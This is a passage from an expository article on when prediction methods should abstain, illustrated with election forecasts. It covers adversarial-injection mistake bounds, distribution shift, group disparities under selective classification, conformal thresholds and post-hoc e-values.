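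The method keeps track of which rules are consistent with all the answers seen. For each new case, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the answer that would leave more uncertainty. If that prediction is wrong, the remaining uncertainty shrinks by a fixed proportion, so the method can't make many mistakes.

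The results depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the possible rules can label in every combination. If the program is given the source of the clean cases, then over T cases it makes at most d × ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, on average, at most two wrongful abstentions. For a million cases and d = 1, the limit is 48 mistakes.

Not knowing the source makes the problem much harder. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first general method. For T cases, its mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4) when balanced. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), provided the adversary fixes the inserted cases in advance. Ignoring constant factors, for a million cases with d = 1, this lowers each count from about 32,000 to about 1,000.

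No method can do much better. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of cases. Yu and Blanchard's version of this bound implies that, over a million cases, some adversary can force an average of at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions.

All these results assume that the adversary can't falsify the answers and that one of the possible rules is always right. No rule based on polls is always right about elections, so the bounds don't apply to election forecasts. In both settings, though, wrongful abstentions are hard to detect because they look the same as justified ones, while wrong predictions are visible in the record.

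### Races unlike the past ones

A forecaster can also refuse cases that the record hardly covers. Divide races into types, let p(x) be the share of past races of type x, and let q(x) be the share expected among the new ones. Let e(x) be the chance that the rule makes a wrong call in a race of that type. If the forecaster uses the rule only for types where q(x) ≤ k × p(x), for some chosen number k, then

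Σ q(x)e(x) ≤ k × Σ p(x)e(x).

The left side is the new wrong-call rate, and the sum on the right is the old rate. If the old rate was 2% and k is 2, the new rate is at most 4%.

Without abstaining, the forecaster could have a much higher error rate. Suppose races with three strong candidates made up 1% of the record and the rule got all of them wrong. They would add only one percentage point to the rule's past error rate, but if they made up 10% of the new races, they would add ten points to its error rate there. With k set to 2, the forecaster can satisfy the bound by abstaining in all of these races or by using the rule in a randomly chosen fifth of them.

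The bound assumes that the rule's error rate within each type of race hasn't changed, and the forecaster has to decide what counts as a type. If the types are detailed enough to include the date, every new race is unfamiliar and the forecaster never makes a call. If they are too broad, a new kind of race is counted as an old one. The forecaster can't detect this second problem in advance from past results, and has to compare the new race itself with past ones.

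Forecasters see the polls for every race before any results arrive. Similarly, in PQ learning, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as the offline counterpart of their problem, a program receives past cases with answers and all the new cases without answers. It then chooses which new cases to refuse, aiming to make few errors on the new cases and to refuse few cases like the old ones. A related approach lets the program refuse the whole batch of new cases.

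### Errors that fall on one group

A limit on wrong calls can hold on average and fail badly for some races, even if nothing has changed. If 90% of a forecaster's calls are in ordinary races and 2% of those are wrong, the other 10% can be wrong 32% of the time without pushing the overall error rate above a 5% limit. The forecaster will see this only by splitting the record by party, region and type of race.

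Raising the threshold may not help. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a superficial clue usually but not always pointed to the right answer. For example, a program looking for fluid around the lungs in X-rays could rely on the chest tubes used to treat it, and so miss the fluid in untreated patients.

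Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On the dataset for predicting celebrities' hair colour, however, accuracy fell in the worst group, because the program's confidence in that group was highest when it was wrong. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose in every group, but unequally. When the program answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

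An election model that relies heavily on incumbency could fail in the same way. If some incumbents are caught up in scandals, the model's most confident forecasts may be for the ones who are going to lose.

Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the classifiers to do about equally well on every group before any abstentions, which requires knowing the groups during training. Changing the confidence score is less reliable. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared two scores for programs that match images to text: the gap between the top two answers' scores, and the top answer's score alone. In a test on birds shown against land or water, with an overall call rate of about 80%, the gap score left the least-answered group 13 to 22 points below the overall call rate. The top score reduced that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised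 overall error by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the top score raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, so neither score is safer everywhere.

Separate thresholds are a more direct remedy. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions, but calibrating each group separately can guarantee it for groups named in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this guarantee to overlapping groups, such as Southern states and open seats. By contrast, in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's patients, a method calibrated on everyone together fell short of its target in 44% of high-risk subgroups.

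Separate thresholds can even allow more calls than a common one. Suppose the error rate is 2% in one group and 20% in another of the same size, and the confidence score is uninformative. A common threshold gives 11% error wherever it is set, so it can't meet a 5% target. With separate thresholds, the forecaster can call every race in the first group and none in the second. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyses this situation and notes that some groups can never be certified.

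More often, the extra protection means making fewer calls. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of easy and hard questions changed. With a separate threshold for each group, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on a science test, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needs its own record of past calls, so certifying an error rate of at most 5% for each of ten types of race would take at least 590 past calls, all correct.

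### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Any forecaster can produce a perfect record by ranking past calls by confidence and setting the threshold just above the most confident wrong one. Suppose 10% of the calls are wrong and confidence is unrelated to which ones. In a long record, an average of nine correct calls will rank above the first mistake, and the forecaster can advertise these as a record without errors. The next call still has a 10% chance of being wrong. A threshold that wasn't announced before the results is a sign of this problem in a published record, and the remedy is again to test the threshold on separate races.

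Choosing the error level after seeing the evidence for a new race causes a subtler problem. Suppose a forecaster uses conformal p-values and announces a 1% error level when the evidence is strong enough, and 5% otherwise. In 1,000 two-candidate contests, the winner's p-value will be 0.01 or less in about 10 and between 0.01 and 0.05 in about another 40. The forecaster therefore makes about 10 errors at a stated level of 1% and about 40 at 5%.

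We can compare switching with a fixed level by scoring each error as 100 points at the 1% level and 20 points at the 5% level. Over the 1,000 contests, either level totals 1,000 points if it is fixed in advance. Switching between them totals 10 × 100 + 40 × 20 = 1,800 points, so the stated levels understate the risk by almost half.

*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) shows how a forecaster can choose the level after seeing the data and still keep the average charge within the fixed-level limit. The forecaster needs an e-value, which works like the winnings from the one-dollar fair bets behind confidence sequences. Winnings of 20 dollars are enough to reject a claim at 5%, and 100 dollars at 1%. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best rules of this kind must be based on e-values, and *Post-Hoc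 Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) extends the idea to confidence intervals from large samples.

Choosing the error level after seeing the data requires much stronger evidence. One common conversion turns a p-value p into an e-value of 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, enough to reject a claim only at the 20% level. Rejecting at the 5% level takes a p-value of about 0.0006, so a forecaster who can commit to a level beforehand should do so.

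Some publishers would rather always name one winner. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets them fix the number of names first, then uses e-values to work out the corresponding error level. A newspaper could print one name for every race along with its error level, although in a close race that level might be too high for the name to be worth printing.
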